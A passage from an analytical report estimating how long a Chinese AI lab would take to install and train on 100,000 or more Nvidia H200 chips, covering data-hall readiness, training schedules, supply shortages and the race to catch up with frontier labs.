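| Hall can take racks | 0 | 2–5 | 12–18 | Code, data and small experiments on old chips |
| Reinforcement learning starts on the first servers | 1 | 3–6 | 13–19 | Installation of the other racks |
| Whole cluster works | 2–3 | 4–8 | 14–21 | Reinforcement learning |
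| First post-trained model, from the existing base model | 3–5 | 5–10 | 15–23 | Final run of the new base model |
| New base model, K3-sized | 3–4 | 5–9 | 15–22 | Post-training of the old model |
| Release of the K3-sized model | 4–7 | 6–12 | 16–25 | Experiments for the next model |
| New base model, Grok 4-sized | 9–10 | 11–15 | 21–28 | Early post-training on checkpoints |

*Months after delivery, rounded up.*

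The schedule allows two to four months for post-training the old model and one to three months for preparing the new one for release. xAI launched Grok 3 about six weeks after pre-training ended. The schedule gives the K3-sized run up to half a month instead of 10 days, to allow for a slow start.

If the data hall is ready, the new base model can be finished as early as the improved old one, because the final run is short. The buyer doesn't have to wait for the whole cluster. On the first 25,000 chips, the K3-sized run would take about 38 days, so a buyer that started it one month after delivery would finish early in the third month.

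A lab with 100,000 chips would probably train something larger. In 90 days, the cluster could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, almost ten times K3's total and about half of Grok 4's. If the data hall were ready when the chips arrived, that run would end about six months after delivery.

A new site delays the large cluster by more than a year, but it need not delay the first post-trained model. The buyer could put 10,000 of the chips into existing halls, where they would need only 13 megawatts. Those chips are enough for substantial post-training, so an improved version of the old model could appear after three to five months under all three conditions, while the other 90,000 chips are still in boxes.

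The schedule is too optimistic for a lab that hasn't settled its design. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu spend on computing for research. If the share is a fifth, as Cunningham suggests for Chinese labs, the research outside the final run would occupy the whole cluster for about 38 days for a K3-sized model. In practice it would take longer, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. For a Grok 4-sized model, it would take more than two years. A lab that wants to train at that scale therefore needs many additional chips for experiments, or a design it can largely copy from published models.

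The H200's age is another problem for a buyer without a hall ready. If the chips arrived in December 2026, a cluster on a new site would start running between February and September 2028. The H200 came out in 2024, so by Khan and colleagues' four-year average, it would then be near the end of its useful life for frontier training. The buyer would do better to rent space at almost any price, or to refit a hall it already uses for something else.

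### Giving users the new chips and training on the old ones

The schedule assumes that the buyer trains only on the new chips. The buyer can gain some time by using them to serve its customers first, which frees older chips for training.

Inference takes up a large share of a lab's computing. In 2025 it used about half of OpenAI's computing, and research and training used the other half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. In 2024, research and training had the larger share.

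Suppose a Chinese lab has 100,000 H800s and uses half of them for inference. An H200 can do the inference work of at least one H800, and each server can start as soon as it passes its own tests. At xAI's fastest estimated pace of 3,400 chips a day, 50,000 H200s could take over the inference in about 15 days. The lab could then train on all 100,000 H800s, twice as many as before, at least a month before the H200s could work as one cluster. According to Khan and colleagues, Nvidia reports that the H200 can run some models twice as fast as the H100 because of its memory, so 25,000 H200s might be enough to take over the inference.

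OpenAI has moved capacity quickly in the other direction. In March 2025 a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million users in an hour, and the company borrowed chips from its research division to serve them, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha.

But not every old chip is useful for training. Companies often spread their inference chips over many cities to be near users, and a data hall built for inference may lack the network that a large training run needs. Old H20s would be useful mainly for rollouts. A lab also may not control the chips that serve its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips, which the labs may be unable to reassign to research.

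Users may also take up the new capacity before the lab can move any chips to training. Emberson and Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. A lab that has been turning customers away would have to keep doing so while it trains, which is expensive if its competitors also receive new chips.

Under China's import policy, by contrast, Beijing wants companies to use H200s for training and domestic chips for inference. A delivery of Huawei's Ascend chips could therefore free the most training capacity. DeepSeek already runs a recent model on Ascend chips, so the 160,000 it reportedly wants for Inner Mongolia could take over its inference work and free its Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek would gain that training capacity long before it could pre-train a model on the Ascend chips.

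The quickest inflow would be chips that someone else has already installed. In 2026 Anthropic got about 300,000 H100-equivalents by renting Colossus 1. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad until the US rule of November 2026. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that published Khan and colleagues' study, had projected that this overseas capacity would be about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the US withdrew the rule, Chinese labs could return to many of these chips within days or weeks, unless someone else had rented them.

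### What a buyer can prepare

A buyer that expects a delivery can prepare halls and code for it, and many Chinese companies now prepare software in advance. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a new model by the AI company SenseTime on the day of its release, November 17, so they must have had access to it beforehand. However, the model has only 9 billion parameters, judging by its name, and the chipmakers only had to run it. A training program for a frontier model needs far more preparation.

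A hall is a more expensive bet. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) gives a reported price of $27,000 for an H200 sold to China, so 100,000 would cost $2.7 billion. If they stay useful for four years, each month in a warehouse costs their owner about $56 million. Having a hall ready would avoid that loss if the chips come, but the buyer has to pay for the hall even if they don't.

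Expectations can also slow an inflow. On November 19, 2026, the day the US rule took effect, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centers, according to Kok and colleagues. If Chinese companies build less because they expect fewer chips, they will have less room for chips that a policy change unexpectedly lets in. Chips that arrived after a sudden reversal in Washington or Beijing would therefore take longer to absorb than the same number arriving on a schedule announced a year ahead.

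### Shortages in a larger inflow

Ten companies that each receive 100,000 H200s would compete for the same servers, parts and people. A million chips need 125,000 eight-chip servers, and each server needs ordinary memory and storage in addition to the fast memory built into the chips. All three were scarce in 2026. The Institute for Progress reports that by October 2025 SK Hynix, one of the three main memory makers, had sold essentially all of its 2026 output of both kinds of memory and of flash storage. Another, Micron, could meet only half to two thirds of demand. Chinese buyers could turn to a domestic supplier, CXMT, but American computer makers were already doing the same.

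Shortages in chip production limit the size of an inflow but don't slow the installation of chips that have already arrived. An H200 that has reached Hong Kong already contains its fast memory, so a shortage of that memory can't delay its installation. By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Nvidia made about 250,000 more by early March, then stopped and switched the production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, because both use the same memory. Chinese orders beyond the existing stock of roughly 950,000 would therefore have to compete with American customers' orders for newer chips.

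With three layers of switches, as in Colossus, a network for 100,000 chips needs up to about 300,000 links, and 600,000 transceivers if all the links are optical. If 1% of the links are faulty, technicians have to find and repair 3,000. Ten such clusters would need up to six million transceivers at about the same time. Chinese companies are among the world's largest makers of transceivers, so China is probably less exposed to a shortage than other buyers, but those companies also supply American customers.

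People may be the hardest of these inputs to increase quickly. Builders seem available, judging by the crews around Envision's Galaxy campus. Engineers who have brought a cluster of 100,000 chips online are much rarer, because few Chinese companies have had one. The second and third clusters would probably take longer than the schedule suggests unless the companies shared staff, which competitors rarely do. By the fifth or sixth cluster, more engineers would have the experience.

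### Do chips or absorption set the pace?

Several American analysts treat chips as the main limit on China's AI, which implies that AI gains would closely follow deliveries. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that Chinese technology firms repeatedly call the chip shortage their greatest bottleneck, and that China has several times the generating capacity of the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity, data, talent and everything else AI needs except chips. He estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would bring forward China's supply of computing by at least two to three years.

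McGuire imagines that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance receive 750,000 H200s each and that each company might put its chips in a single data center. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, each data center would need 975 megawatts of IT power, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. McGuire's estimate includes no time for building them. He also argues that the four companies spend little on data centers because they can't get chips. If he is right, few suitable data centers would be available for a surprise delivery, which weakens the idea that gains would follow quickly. Chinese companies have built many data centers since he wrote, shortly after the H200 announcement of December 2025, but three million H200s would still need about 3.9 gigawatts, or 16% of the country's data-center capacity.

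Installation could instead be the bottleneck, delaying gains until a year or more after delivery. *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (Xu, 2024), a newsletter article about Nvidia's Blackwell chips, forecast in October 2024 that the gap would widen in 2026, at least 14 months later. Installation taking about a year could explain that lag, but so could slow deliveries. A year is too long an estimate for H200s going into a ready hall, since CoreWeave and xAI needed three months or less. Blackwell chips were harder to install because they were new and often came in liquid-cooled racks, while the H200 is an old product whose faults engineers know well.

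How much installation time matters depends partly on what one measures. The Institute for Progress and McGuire mostly count how much computing China can buy in a year, so a few months of installation make little difference. Installation time matters more for estimating when the chips start work. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and only about 12 million if it takes two. When sales grow this fast, even a short delay leaves 20 to 40% of all chips sold idle at any moment.

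Prices offer one way to tell whether chips or powered halls are the limit. If chips are scarce, the price of uninstalled chips rises. If powered halls are scarce, uninstalled chips are hard to sell, and the rent for working ones rises. In mainland China, the price of an uninstalled H200 server tripled in the year to October 2026, which fits a shortage of chips.

In the United States it was the other way round. Nvidia's recorded sales of H100s and H200s outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, by the Institute for Progress' count. Meanwhile, the typical rent for an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. At that rent, a $30,000 chip in constant use earns back its price in about ten months, not counting the server, building and power. Yet Nvidia had 700,000 chips unsold, probably because American companies had too little powered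 space and preferred to fill it with newer chips.

A large delivery to China would provide a better test. If most of the chips were running three months later and the price of uninstalled servers stayed high, the Institute for Progress and McGuire would be right about China. If the price of servers fell toward Nvidia's list price while landlords raised their rents, absorption would be a tighter limit than chip supply. Satellite images of cooling equipment and the procurement notices that Reuters has studied would give a rough count of the chips running.

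Chinese labs' loss of overseas computing in November 2026 is the opposite case, a sudden drop in the supply of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that it could lengthen the development of a future Hunyuan model and said it "sets everyone back in China". If Chinese releases slow down within a few months, chips were probably scarce in China as well, since otherwise the labs could have moved their work to idle domestic chips. However, this case can't show how long labs take to put new chips to use, because a loss takes effect immediately, unlike a delivery.

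So far, the evidence for a chip shortage in China is stronger. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the newest domestic chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 in December 2026 and named limited computing power as the main reason. These companies have an interest in asking for more chips, but prices also point to a shortage. For a delivery of 100,000 or 200,000 H200s, chip supply is therefore probably the limit, and absorption adds a few months. For a million or more, data halls, parts and experienced staff would probably become the limit within the first six months.

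### Catching up with a moving frontier

Other labs keep training during those months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest runs will be about 1.7 to 2.6 times as big as at delivery when a buyer with a ready hall releases its K3-sized model four to seven months later. They will be 2.2 to 5 times as big if the buyer has to refit a hall, and about 9 to 29 times as big if it has to build a new site.

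If a delivery gives a lab five times as many chips but the lab needs a year to put them to work, it therefore only keeps pace with the leaders. To gain on them, the lab has to put the chips to work in less than a year or keep receiving more. The leaders' budgets suggest that the trend has not yet slowed much. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar also buys more computing than it did a year earlier.

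How long a lab needs to catch up depends on which model it is trying to match. If a data hall is ready, 100,000 H200s delivered in December 2026 could match Grok 4's training compute by about October 2027, when Grok 4 would be 27 months old. If the largest runs have followed the trend since Grok 4, they now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the same cluster would need more than five years for a run of that size.

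Followers trail the leaders by less in ability than in computing, because they can copy methods that the leaders had to discover by experiment. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months after the latest restrictions. A lab with a hall ready could release a new model in about the time that now separates it from the leaders, but a lab that needed a new site would take at least 16 months, much longer than the gap.

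The chips also become outdated. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, which is newer than the H200. A Chinese lab that opened a 130-megawatt hall full of H200s in 2028 would be competing with American halls that get many times as much computing from the same power. China has the electricity to make up part of the difference, but the lab would have to build more halls to use it.
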